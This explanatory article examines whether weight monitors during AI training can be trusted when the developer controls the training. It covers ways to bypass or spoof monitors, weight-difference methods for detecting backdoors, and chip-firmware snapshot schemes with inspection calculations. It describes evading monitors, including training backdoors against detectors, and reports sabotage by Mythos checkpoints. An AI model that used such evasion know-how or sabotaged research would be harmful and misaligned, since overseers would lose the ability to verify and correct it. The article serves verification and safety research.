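# Can a training-time weight monitor be trusted when the monitored developer controls the training?

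## What a weight monitor is, and what control of training lets a developer do

A weight monitor is a program or device that records or analyses a neural network's weights during training. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what the finished network does. Weight monitors belong to the young field of AI verification. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a beneficial model and training a criminal one take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so an outsider who only counts chips, without looking inside the machines, cannot tell them apart.

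The developer, which technical papers call the "prover", trains the model and normally runs the machines, writes the code and keeps the logs. The verifier is the outside party that wants to know whether the developer kept to the rules. An in-environment monitor runs on machines or inside software that the developer controls, so the developer handles its readings before anyone else sees them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) makes a similar point about the activity counters built into chips. These read silicon that the operator controls, and the tamper-resistant read paths they would need "do not yet exist".

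### Training in miniature

For example, a courier firm might use a model to predict how many minutes a delivery will take. The model multiplies the distance in kilometres by one weight and the number of stops by another, then adds the two results. The weights start at 2.0 and 1.0.

The firm feeds in a batch of two past deliveries: 3 km with 4 stops, which took 20 minutes, and 1 km with 2 stops, which took 6. The model predicts 10 and 4, which are 10 and 2 minutes too low. For each weight, the training program multiplies each error by the matching input, averages over the batch, and adds a hundredth of the result to that weight. This first update changes the weights to 2.16 and 1.22 and raises the predictions to about 11.4 and 4.6. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment, such as a file that holds "after update 1: 2.16, 1.22". The training transcript is the record of how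 the model was supposedly trained. It consists of the data in the order they were used, the settings (the starting weights and the factor of one hundredth), and the checkpoints.

Large models differ from this one mostly in scale. Their weights do not fit into the memory of a single chip, so engineers split them into pieces called shards and put one on each chip. Every shard changes with every update. In the courier example, chip A would hold 2.16 and chip B 1.22, and a monitor on chip A would record only one of the two numbers.

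### Identifying a run and judging a model

Shavit lists what a verifier might establish by following a training run: the total computation, properties of the data (for example, whether a language model's text included code for exploiting security holes), settings such as the share of steps that used reinforcement learning, and the finished model's scores on ability tests. Kimpson and colleagues note that a US executive order once set a reporting requirement based on computation, which covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

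A verifier cannot read any of this from the weights alone. It can work out the computation from the network's design and the amount of data processed, but both come from the transcript, which the developer supplies. The verifier uses the weights to check that the transcript is the true one. Shavit argues that a shard of a large model works as a fingerprint because it holds millions or billions of values, almost wholly fixed by the settings and the order of the data, and another legitimate run would be very unlikely to produce the same ones. He calls it plausible, but does not prove, that a developer would find it very hard to construct a second convincing transcript for the same shard. Under his proposal, chip firmware would log such shards at random moments.

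A monitor of this sort identifies a training run. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that does the same. A program running alongside the training script writes a signed, append-only record of the updates, so that outsiders can later check whether a given piece of data was used in training. The record does not include an assessment of whether the model is dangerous.

Other monitors evaluate the model. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes one that subtracts a model's weights before fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) from its weights afterwards, and treats the dominant directions of the difference as signs of newly acquired behaviour. A verifier can also load a checkpoint and test it like any other model. Comparing results across checkpoints can show whether a trait is forming, which testing only the final model would not. Anthropic, the company behind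 the Claude models, gave two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview partly completed tasks that already contained small acts of sabotage against research. According to the forum post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, the earlier checkpoint continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%, compared with 3% for the older Opus 4.6.

Judging weights is currently harder than identifying them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current techniques for understanding a network's inner workings inadequate for reliably verifying those workings to another party. A judgment is also useful only if the monitor has identified the right set of weights.

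### What the developer controls

A developer can evade a monitor in two ways. The developer can bypass it by training where nothing is monitored, or spoof it by feeding it data that look compliant but do not reflect the real training. Ordinary control of a training run makes both possible.

| Under the developer's control | Room to bypass | Room to spoof |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Start a run without the monitor | Pass the monitor numbers other than the ones in training |
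| Data | Add material outside the declared set | Declare a cleaner list than the one in use |
| Operating system | Pause the monitor, or run jobs out of its reach | Change what the monitor reads from memory |
| Hardware | Use chips unknown to the verifier | Interfere with the chip's own counters and logs |
| Storage | Keep some checkpoints elsewhere | Replace a saved checkpoint or edit a log |
| Network | Move work to another site | Drop or alter messages on their way to the verifier |

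Liu and Sharma's threat model covers most of this table. Their trainer has full user-level control of the training script, the data pipeline, memory and storage. They assume no boundary between the trainer and the program that compiles the evidence, so the two may collude. Kimpson and colleagues consider an operator who also sets the machines' number formats, clock speeds and idle states.

A developer can bypass the monitor without intending to cheat. Saving weights takes time, because in a large cluster the other chips may have to wait while one of them makes its copy. An engineer who turns off the logging to meet a deadline leaves the same gap in the record as someone who turns it off to cheat.

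### Four conditions of trust

Suppose the courier firm has promised a regulator that it will keep hospital deliveries out of its training data, and has accepted a monitor that saves both weights at the start and after every update. The regulator can rely on the result only if four conditions are met.

Coverage is the condition that every relevant training run passes through the monitor. If the firm trains a second copy of the model on hospital deliveries, using a machine without the monitor, the regulator's log will be accurate but will omit that run. Coverage is hard to prove because the developer has to show that no unmonitored run took place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the usual approach, "compute accounting", in which the developer documents all the work its data centres did, shows that none of it contributed to a forbidden run, and shows that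 the total adds up to the centres' capacity. This does not account for undeclared chips. Shavit noted in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme needs, and that governments might not be able to locate them.

Fidelity means that the monitor receives the actual weights being trained. Here the firm uses a single machine with the monitor running, but it feeds the monitor a prepared series of harmless-looking weights while the chips hold weights trained on hospital data. The log has no gaps, but the run it records never took place.

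Interpretation is the condition that the recorded weights are enough to judge whether the developer kept the rule. Suppose the log is complete and genuine, and shows weights of 2.0 and 1.0 at the start and 2.16 and 1.22 after one update. The two deliveries above produce exactly that change, but so does a single delivery of 8 km with 11 stops that took 29 minutes. That delivery might have gone to a hospital, so the two weights alone can't show whether the developer kept the rule. With a billion weights, an accidental match like this is of little concern, by Shavit's fingerprint argument, but the regulator then needs the transcript and a reliable way to test it. When a monitor is used to judge the model, its method may also miss the trait in question.

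The last condition, reporting, is that the monitor's result reaches the verifier complete and unaltered. The courier's monitor may work perfectly, but the regulator still won't get the full result if the findings go to the firm's own compliance office, which forwards a summary. Developers do edit what the public receives, sometimes for defensible reasons. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its risk report on Mythos Preview, omits passages that the company thought would assist misuse or reveal commercial secrets. Anthropic gave the full text to an internal team, promised it to some external reviewers, and said it would ask both groups whether the redactions were appropriate. Other readers have to trust that they were.

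Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the verifier's task along similar lines in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The verifier must check that declared work happened as declared, that it had the required properties, that known data centres did no other sizeable work, and that no hidden data centres exist. They add that a scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, because a developer who wants to cheat will choose the part where detection is least likely. If checks on coverage would expose a violation 95% of the time and checks on fidelity 20% of the time, the regulator's chance of catching a cheating developer is near 20%. This rule slightly overstates a scheme's strength, because several small violations in different places can add up to a large one.

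### Hashes, trusted execution and attestation

Most proposals for repairing these conditions draw on the same few tools.

A hash commitment is a short fingerprint of data that fixes the data without revealing them. The developer runs a checkpoint through a public mathematical function and hands over the resulting string, which will no longer match if even one digit of the checkpoint changes. An outsider could work out two short weights from their hash by guessing and checking, but not billions of weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) shows how an auditor can use hashes at scale. The auditor stores only the strings, later picks some at random, and demands the original data for examination in a facility that keeps the contents confidential. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random challenges find at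 least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, however many records exist. With one record in a thousand false, 3,200 challenges succeed about 96% of the time. The commitment reveals later changes to a record but not whether the record was true to begin with, because a false checkpoint can be hashed just like a real one.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that hardware isolates from the machine's operator. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the processor encrypts the TEE's memory so that even the operating system cannot read it. In principle, a monitor inside a TEE would run on the developer's machine but be out of the developer's reach.

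An attestation is a signed statement from a chip about which code it is running. It contains a hash of the code and configuration the TEE started with. It also includes a fresh challenge from the verifier, which prevents anyone from presenting an old statement as new. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer too.

### Three kinds of developer

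How robust a monitor needs to be depends on who might try to evade it, and researchers have considered at least three quite different adversaries.

The mildest case is a developer that makes honest mistakes. Anthropic reported that it found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview, and that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes one of these errors. In about 8% of training episodes, the program that scored the model's work also received its chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning that precedes an answer. Developers try to avoid this because a model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good but no longer reflects what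 it is doing. The fault went unnoticed for a long time and affected three models. Redwood thinks that checking 100 random inputs to the scoring program would probably have caught it. At a rate of 8%, the chance that 100 random inputs include no faulty one is about 1 in 4,000. The same check would very likely have missed an earlier fault, which affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples.

An in-environment monitor is a reasonable way to catch mistakes like these, because nobody is feeding it false data. But it has to record the relevant data, and a log of weights alone would probably not have exposed the chain-of-thought error, which was in the code around the model.

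Shavit designs for a developer he calls a "covert adversary", one that would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. The verifier therefore only has to make cheating too risky, not impossible, which is why random sampling is so useful. An open refusal to cooperate counts as evidence of guilt, as it would in a financial audit. An in-environment monitor is weakest on fidelity in this case, because the covert adversary runs the machine that supplies the readings. Liu and Sharma assume a malicious trainer of roughly this type. They assume that it cannot break standard cryptography and that it cannot forge or extract one protected component of their software, and their practical system relies on the second assumption.

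The adversary may also be a government. Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which covers how the United States and China, both well-resourced, could check each other. A government has unlimited physical access to its own chips, and according to Shavit, hardware security specialists generally accept that such access can undermine attestation. It can also order companies to help it. Baker and colleagues consider a coordinated effort in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all collude against the verifier, leaving none of them to vouch for a signed statement. The two sides also can't easily agree on a chip they both trust, because no single technique for vetting a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, according to a survey cited by Cankaya and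 colleagues.

In response, Shavit proposes sending inspectors rather than relying on remote statements alone. Most attacks on hardware damage the chip in ways that would be very hard to hide from an inspector, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging, which shows traces of interference. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect that physical access to data centres can often replace technology that does not exist yet, provided the governments concerned are willing to let inspectors in.

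## Monitors that look for new behaviours in weight changes

A verifier that has the right weights still has to work out what the model has learned. Weight Watch, the method from *Watch the Weights* (since revised), tries to do this by examining how fine-tuning changes a language model's weights. It mainly targets backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a secret trigger phrase. Ordinary testing tends to miss them because the tester would have to guess the trigger. In *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*, a summary of their own work, Zhong and Raghunathan say the method could be a "useful low-cost tool in the monitoring toolbox".

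### How Weight Watch works

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer's weights are arranged in matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. When the model runs, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Weight Watch takes the two matrices in each layer that write to these activations. It subtracts the base (pre-fine-tuning) version of each matrix from the fine-tuned version to get the difference, Δ*W*.

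The program then applies singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard operation that writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

Δ*W* = *σ*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + *σ*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + …

In each part, *v* is an input direction of the matrix, *u* is an output direction, and the singular value *σ* is the strength of the link between them. Weight Watch keeps the output directions of the 20 parts with the largest *σ*.

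The operator then calibrates the program by running the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations, about 50,000 in the backdoor experiments. For each direction, the program records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the model's activations. Cosine similarity is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After calibration, the program flags any input that takes a similarity more than 0.01 outside its recorded range.

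Suppose the courier firm's next model takes the distance in kilometres and a marker that is 1 for a hospital and 0 for any other address, and predicts the minutes and the cost in euros. The base model adds 2.00 minutes and 0.50 euros per kilometre, and 1.00 minute and 0.30 euros for a hospital. After fine-tuning, these have become 2.08 and 0.44 per kilometre, and 1.60 and 1.10 for a hospital. The difference is a two-by-two matrix:

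| Change in | Per kilometre | For a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Euros | −0.06 | 0.80 |

The two columns happen to be at right angles (0.08 × 0.60 − 0.06 × 0.80 = 0), so each column gives one component of the singular value decomposition, and its length is the singular value. The hospital column has length 1 and output direction (0.6, 0.8). The distance column has length 0.1 and output direction (0.8, −0.6). Most of what the model learned concerns hospitals, and the monitor keeps the direction (0.6, 0.8).

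An ordinary delivery of 1 km gives the activations (2.08, 0.44), whose cosine similarity with (0.6, 0.8) is 0.75. Longer trips scale both activations equally, so the similarity stays at 0.75. A hospital delivery of 1 km gives (3.68, 1.54) and a similarity of 0.86, so the monitor flags it, although nobody programmed it to look for hospitals.

The way training updates weights gives a reason to expect a backdoor to stand out like this. Each update is an error multiplied by an input. If the same input keeps recurring, every update shares that input's direction. Their sum does too, so its decomposition has only one part. Zhong and Raghunathan derive this for a single repeated example. A fixed trigger phrase that recurs across many examples is plausibly close to that case, though real fine-tuning is messier than the derivation assumes.

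The false alarm rate also has an upper bound. Among *n* ordinary inputs, each has a 1/*n* chance of scoring highest on a given direction and a 1/*n* chance of scoring lowest. With *t* directions, a new ordinary input has at most about a 2*t*/*n* chance of falling outside the range for at least one of them. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs, that bound is 4%.

### What Weight Watch caught

The backdoored models were all versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, and most of their triggers, such as "BadMagic", made them comply with harmful requests. Five were fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices, together called an adapter. Nine had all their weights fine-tuned, and five were trained with reinforcement learning. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested three models after "unlearning", which is training meant to remove knowledge of the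 Harry Potter books, knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity, or harmful answers in general.

In the revised version, the monitor had flagged a median of 100% of backdoor uses and 91.0% of queries about unlearned content by the end of the model's answer. On ordinary conversations, the false positive rate was below 1% for the backdoored models and at most 1.8% for the others.

The monitor did worse than the medians on some models. On the model that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it caught only 36% of the relevant queries. On one LoRA model with several alternative triggers, it flagged 27% of triggered prompts before the model answered and 67% afterwards. Two of those triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in the calibration conversations, so the monitor treated them as normal. On a model retrained with rarer triggers, it flagged 53% before the model answered,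 up from 27%. Whoever picks the calibration conversations therefore has some influence over what the monitor can detect.

The results most relevant to monitoring during training come from the fully fine-tuned models, which the researchers saved every 100 steps. At step 100, before the backdoors matured around step 250, the monitor flagged every triggered prompt in the six models that had a single trigger or needed two triggers together. It flagged 71% to 84% of triggered prompts in the three models with alternative triggers.

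All these figures are for prompts that contained the trigger. A regulator who has never seen the trigger can still inspect the directions by collecting the conversations that align most strongly with each one and summarising what they have in common. In a test on three public models, this method revealed frequent emoji use in Qwen 2.5, which used them in 50% of suitable replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama 3.1. But it found no political direction in OLMo, although roughly 2% to 4% of the fine-tuning data the researchers sampled was political. They suggest that this data did not change the model's behaviour much. That explanation is sensible, but it means that a verifier checking a rule about data, like the courier firm's promise about hospitals, cannot take a missing direction as proof that the data were absent.

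### Comparing an update with a bad direction

Weight Watch finds directions without knowing beforehand what they mean. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* starts instead from a trait that somebody already worries about. Its authors fine-tune the same model twice, once on answers that show the trait and once on answers that show its opposite, and subtract one set of weights from the other:

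*w* = *θ*<sub>+</sub> − *θ*<sub>−</sub>

Subtracting the good fine-tune's weight change from the bad one's gives *w* and cancels whatever the two changes have in common. The monitor then checks a later training run by computing the cosine similarity between *w* and that run's weight change, *τ*. In a model with two weights, for example, if the bad fine-tune changed them by (0.5, 0.0) and the good one by (0.1, 0.3), then *w* is (0.4, −0.3). An update of (0.8, −0.5) scores above 0.99, and an update of (0.3, 0.4) scores 0.

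The paper tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. With a few exceptions, updates from data that cause emergent misalignment could be identified by their similarity to an "evil" direction. The paper calls this "preliminary evidence". The method is appealing because nobody has to find a prompt on which the model misbehaves, so in principle a verifier could run the comparison on every checkpoint.

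They also acknowledge three limits. A single number for evilness is hard to act on. The direction comes from bad behaviour that humans can recognise, and subtler misalignment may not resemble it. If a model became misaligned through its own reasoning while in use, its weights would not change, so the monitor would find nothing.

How well these monitors work depends heavily on the choice of direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used a different one, the direction in which a small change to the starting weights would raise misalignment fastest. That direction did not separate harmful from harmless fine-tuning. A first training step on benign chat was closer to it than the full weight change that had produced a broadly misaligned model.

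*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked seven directions at once in a model's activations, not its weights. Over 468 checkpoints, its monitors missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the rest. The paper also found that harmless fine-tuning can move a model a long way along these directions, and that only the pattern across all seven distinguished harmless fine-tuning from dangerous fine-tuning. This is a reason to distrust any monitor that reduces a checkpoint to one score.

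### Screening adapters from weights alone

Public repositories host LoRA adapters from many contributors, and running each one on test prompts would be slow and would probably miss backdoor triggers. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* tests a screen that checks adapters' weights for backdoors without running the model. The screen classified 500 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, 400 clean and 100 poisoned, with 97% accuracy and a false positive rate under 2%.

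The screen relies on simple statistics of each adapter's singular values, such as the largest one's share of their sum. In the courier example that share is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%. A backdoor that links one trigger to one response should produce an unusually concentrated update.

A revised version, *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026), extended the test to three model families. The researchers computed five statistics for each of four matrices and trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per family. The classifier made no mistakes on 100 new adapters per family, half of them poisoned.

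This result is less conclusive than it sounds. Catching all fifty poisoned adapters is still compatible with a true miss rate of almost 6%. The new adapters also had the same two triggers and poisoning rates as the training examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) achieved perfect separation too, but it used the size of the update, which was among the weakest clues for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. The signs that reveal a backdoor may therefore depend a good deal on how the researchers made it.

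Monitors perform worse when the behaviour is unfamiliar. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) compares each update with reference updates from harmful and harmless fine-tuning. It reports AUROC, the chance that a random bad update scores higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing. The method scored 0.995 when 5% of the training data were harmful, but only 0.232 on backdoors, which is worse than guessing. Adding backdoored examples to the references raised the backdoor score to 0.721. An adaptation of Weight Watch that used only the weight differences scored 0.456.

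Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tried to add explanations to such a screen. A script lists the words that a weight change affects most, and a language model compares this list with a description of the update's intended purpose. The language model found 40 of 47 backdoors that sent web requests to the wrong address, described all 40 correctly, and flagged 7 of 320 clean updates. It found none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, for which the script hardly ever listed the revealing words, and only 2 of 16 updates with harmful behaviours proposed by another language model. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also aims to describe weight changes in natural language.

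Bulut also gave the same reader a page comparing the old and new models' outputs on six example tasks. With this page, the reader found 46 of the 47 backdoors and 41 of the 48 adapters. A verifier who can run the model should evidently do so as well. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports a compatible result. Its best weight-based method named the backdoor among its first ten words in 11 of 12 settings, and weight-based methods failed in different cases from methods based on activations or outputs.

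It is also unclear how well these monitors work on large models. Bulut's main experiments used a model with 270 million weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a weight-based screen whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Khilar also quotes the conclusion of TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoors, that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". Frontier models are far larger than any in these tests.

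### What these results take for granted

Every method that works from a weight difference needs a trustworthy starting point. If the courier firm hands over a "base" model that already adds 1.60 minutes and 1.10 euros for a hospital, the hospital column of the difference is zero and the monitor finds nothing there. Someone who downloads an adapter for a public base model can easily check the starting point. When a developer trains its own base model, the verifier has to take the developer's word for which checkpoint came first and what went into it. Initial training is even harder to monitor this way because it starts from random weights, so the difference contains everything the model has learned.

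The test models are also unusually easy to interpret, because researchers typically train each one on a single narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that such training biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools reveal the subject, even when the model is run on random text. A company that trains a model on many subjects at once would probably leave a fainter trace of each.

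The researchers made or downloaded the weights they analysed, so they tested interpretation and assumed fidelity. A verifier who receives weights from a developer has to establish fidelity separately, for example with a record of training such as the one Liu and Sharma propose.

Most of the tests also assume a developer who does not train against the monitor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues state this assumption, Bulut did not test against a developer who knows the method, and Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that their method is not robust to such a developer. Khilar did test a method against this kind of training. The method ranks every word in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight change acts on it, compared with clean fine-tunes, and its top-ranked word was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. When models were trained to keep that ranking uninformative, the method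 recovered nothing, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The method may be fragile partly because it detects a side effect of the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights it examines to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

A better statistic might fix some of this, but there is a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical method, even with full access to the weights. The full-access result covers models that learn over random features, a simple kind of two-layer network. Khilar lists later extensions to image classifiers and a class of deeper networks, but none to large language models.

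Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn the trigger rule, just as training did. This should reassure a company worried about outsiders tampering with its data, but it is much less useful to a verifier who suspects the developer. A developer who controls the whole training process can also set the weights directly, and Kaneko's proof does not cover that case.

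## Weight snapshots logged by chip firmware

The monitors that compare weights all need genuine weights. In 2023, Shavit proposed a way to obtain them from a developer's data centre, an early design often cited in later work on AI verification. The chips' firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions, would log snapshots of the weights.

### From the chip to the inspector

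At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of its memory that holds the weights to the developer's own storage. The firmware also hashes the copy. It then either writes the hash into on-chip memory that only the firmware can change, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. If the hash goes to a server, the chip stays frozen until the server acknowledges the message, so the developer cannot drop the message unnoticed.

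Later, the verifier picks a random sample of the developer's chips. An inspector examines them on site, or the developer removes the storage drives and ships the chips to a neutral site. The inspector checks each chip's serial number, which also shows that the developer has not resold it, then reads the hashes and looks for signs of tampering. For each hash, the developer must produce the original shard and the training transcript behind it, and the verifier checks the transcript by replaying parts of the run. The developer's data and weights stay confidential because the replay happens on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

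In the courier example, the firmware might freeze chip A after the first update and log the hash of 2.16. The firm would then need a transcript in which chip A's weight is 2.16 at that point, even for a tiny run, because no one can tell from a shard how much training came before it.

The timing has to be random because the developer controls what is in the chip's memory. If the courier firm knew that the firmware copied the weights at noon, it could load harmless ones shortly before. With random timing, it would have to keep the harmless weights in memory all the time, and the chip could not train anything else. Shavit also considers having a trusted server trigger the snapshots, but the signal would pass through the developer's machines, and he has no solution for a developer who swaps the weights before passing it on.

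The logged shard serves as the run's fingerprint. Even if the verifier rounded every value to a single bit, a million values would allow 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> patterns, so an accidental match is practically impossible. A more serious worry is that the developer could deliberately build a fake around a genuine shard. Shavit's intuition is that this would be about as hard as faking the whole model. The weights in a shard change in response to signals from the rest of the network, so the developer would have to invent surrounding weights and data that produce the right signals at every step.

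### How many chips to inspect

The verifier does not need to inspect every chip, only enough of them to find at least one from any large forbidden run. Shavit gives the number as:

*s* ≥ [ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − (*H*/(*aTC*))(1 − e<sup>−*fT*<sub>m</sub></sup>))] · (*T*<sub>m</sub>/*T*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | To be found |
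| *p* | Desired probability of catching the run | 0.9 |
| *H* | Operations in the training run | 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| *a* | Operations one chip performs per day | 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| *T* | Length of the run in days | 365 |
| *C* | Chips the developer has | 100,000 |
| *f* | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| *T*<sub>m</sub> | Length of a monitoring period in days | 30 |

The value of *a* is for NVIDIA's H100 chip, and *H* is a projection for a 280-billion-weight version of Chinchilla, the language model in the paper's title.

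Dividing *H* by *a* shows that the run would take one chip about 114,600 days, or 314 chips one year. A chip picked at random from the 100,000 therefore has a 0.314% chance of being one of the 314, which is *H*/(*aTC*).

The chip must also have logged a snapshot. It logs them at random times at an average rate *f*, so the chance of none in a monitoring period of length *T*<sub>m</sub> is e<sup>−*fT*<sub>m</sub></sup>. With three expected in 30 days, that chance is about 5%, so the chance of at least one is about 95%. Multiplying 0.314% by 95% gives about 0.298% for *q*, the chance that a single inspection exposes the run.

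If the verifier makes *n* inspections over the whole run, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which must be no more than 1 − *p*, or 10%. So *n* must be at least ln(0.1)/ln(1 − 0.00298), which is about 771. Multiplying by *T*<sub>m</sub>/*T* spreads these inspections over the year, at about 63 per monitoring period. The paper's table also gives 771 a year for this case, which is fewer than 1% of the chips.

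When *q* is small, the yearly number of inspections is nearly proportional to the size of the fleet and inversely proportional to the size of the run. If a developer stretches a run over more time on fewer chips, the verifier gets more rounds of inspection, so the chance of detection falls only slightly (by less than 5%, Shavit calculates). Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely.

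The snapshot rate is a compromise between limiting interruptions to training and limiting inspections. Taking one snapshot per chip every hundred days instead of every ten would interrupt training a tenth as often, but would raise the number of inspections from 771 to about 2,830.

If a rule forbids runs above *H* operations, a snapshot from the first *H* operations does not prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. The formula therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach 2*H*. To catch runs of size *H*, a verifier must use *H*/2 in the formula, which roughly doubles the number of inspections. Catching a run before it finishes requires an even lower threshold and rolling inspections.

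### The same calculation with 2026 figures

NVIDIA says its current Rubin chip performs 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, four times the H100 figure above, so *a* is 3.456 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per day. The research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used computing power equal to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. About 436,000 Rubin chips would match that.

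Training increasingly uses 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but much faster. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* says this format is probably standard for the initial training of frontier models, and estimates that Claude Mythos took about 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train. A Rubin chip performs 17.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second. The table uses the same *p*, *f*, *T* and *T*<sub>m</sub> as before.

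| Case | Run size *H* | Fleet *C* | Chips needed for a one-year run | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 100,000 | 314 | 771 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 436,000 | 3,964 | 265 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 436,000 | 906 | 1,165 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 10<sup>27</sup> | 436,000 | 1,812 | 582 |

A real frontier run would take less than a year. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that at today's pace of progress, a run longer than about four and a half months would lose out to one that started later with better hardware and software. Assuming a 120-day run instead barely changes the result, reducing the number of inspections from 265 to 263. The formula also assumes that chips run at full speed. At the 40% utilisation assumed in the forum post, a run uses two and a half times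 as many chip-days and is correspondingly easier to find.

The largest runs still require few inspections, but the number grows quickly if the rule covers smaller ones. In 2023, Shavit estimated that finding a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations anywhere in the world would take 232,000 inspections a year, assuming ten million chips three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 nuclear inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. With a limit of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about five inspectors would be enough. But as algorithms improve, reaching a given level of ability takes less computation each year, so a rule about what a model can do becomes steadily more expensive to enforce.

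It is harder to estimate how much the snapshots would slow the developer's training. If each of the nearly 4,000 chips in the 16-bit Rubin example froze for one snapshot every ten days, there would be about 400 freezes a day, and each could hold up the whole run.

### Trusting the firmware

All of this assumes that the firmware logs the weights, but a developer might install a version that does not. Shavit proposes hardware that accepts only firmware signed by the chipmaker, which would sign only versions with logging. The chip must also block a return to older signed versions without logging, and should attest to its firmware well before an inspection, in case the developer updates it at the last minute. As a precedent, he mentions that NVIDIA used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics chips. The news article he cites is about NVIDIA reinstating that limit, so the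 precedent is only partly encouraging.

Signatures do not help if the chipmaker colludes with the developer and signs firmware with a hidden way to turn off logging. Shavit suggests open-source designs for the hardware component that checks signatures, so that a distrustful verifier can look for backdoors. Google's OpenTitan project has produced one, and Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD have agreed to adopt another, called Caliptra. An open design does not prove that the factory built the chip to match it. Shavit considers supply-chain attacks a major global problem and does not claim to solve it.

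Even untampered firmware may be unable to locate the weights, because different training programs store them in different regions of memory. The firmware could log the regions that the developer says contain the weights, together with the compiled program, so that the verifier can later compare the program with its source code. A stricter option is for the chip to run only training programs that a trusted server has checked and signed. This would verify the weights' location before the program runs, but every change to the code would need the server's approval. Developers would probably resist this because they change their code often.

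### Why inspectors visit a random sample

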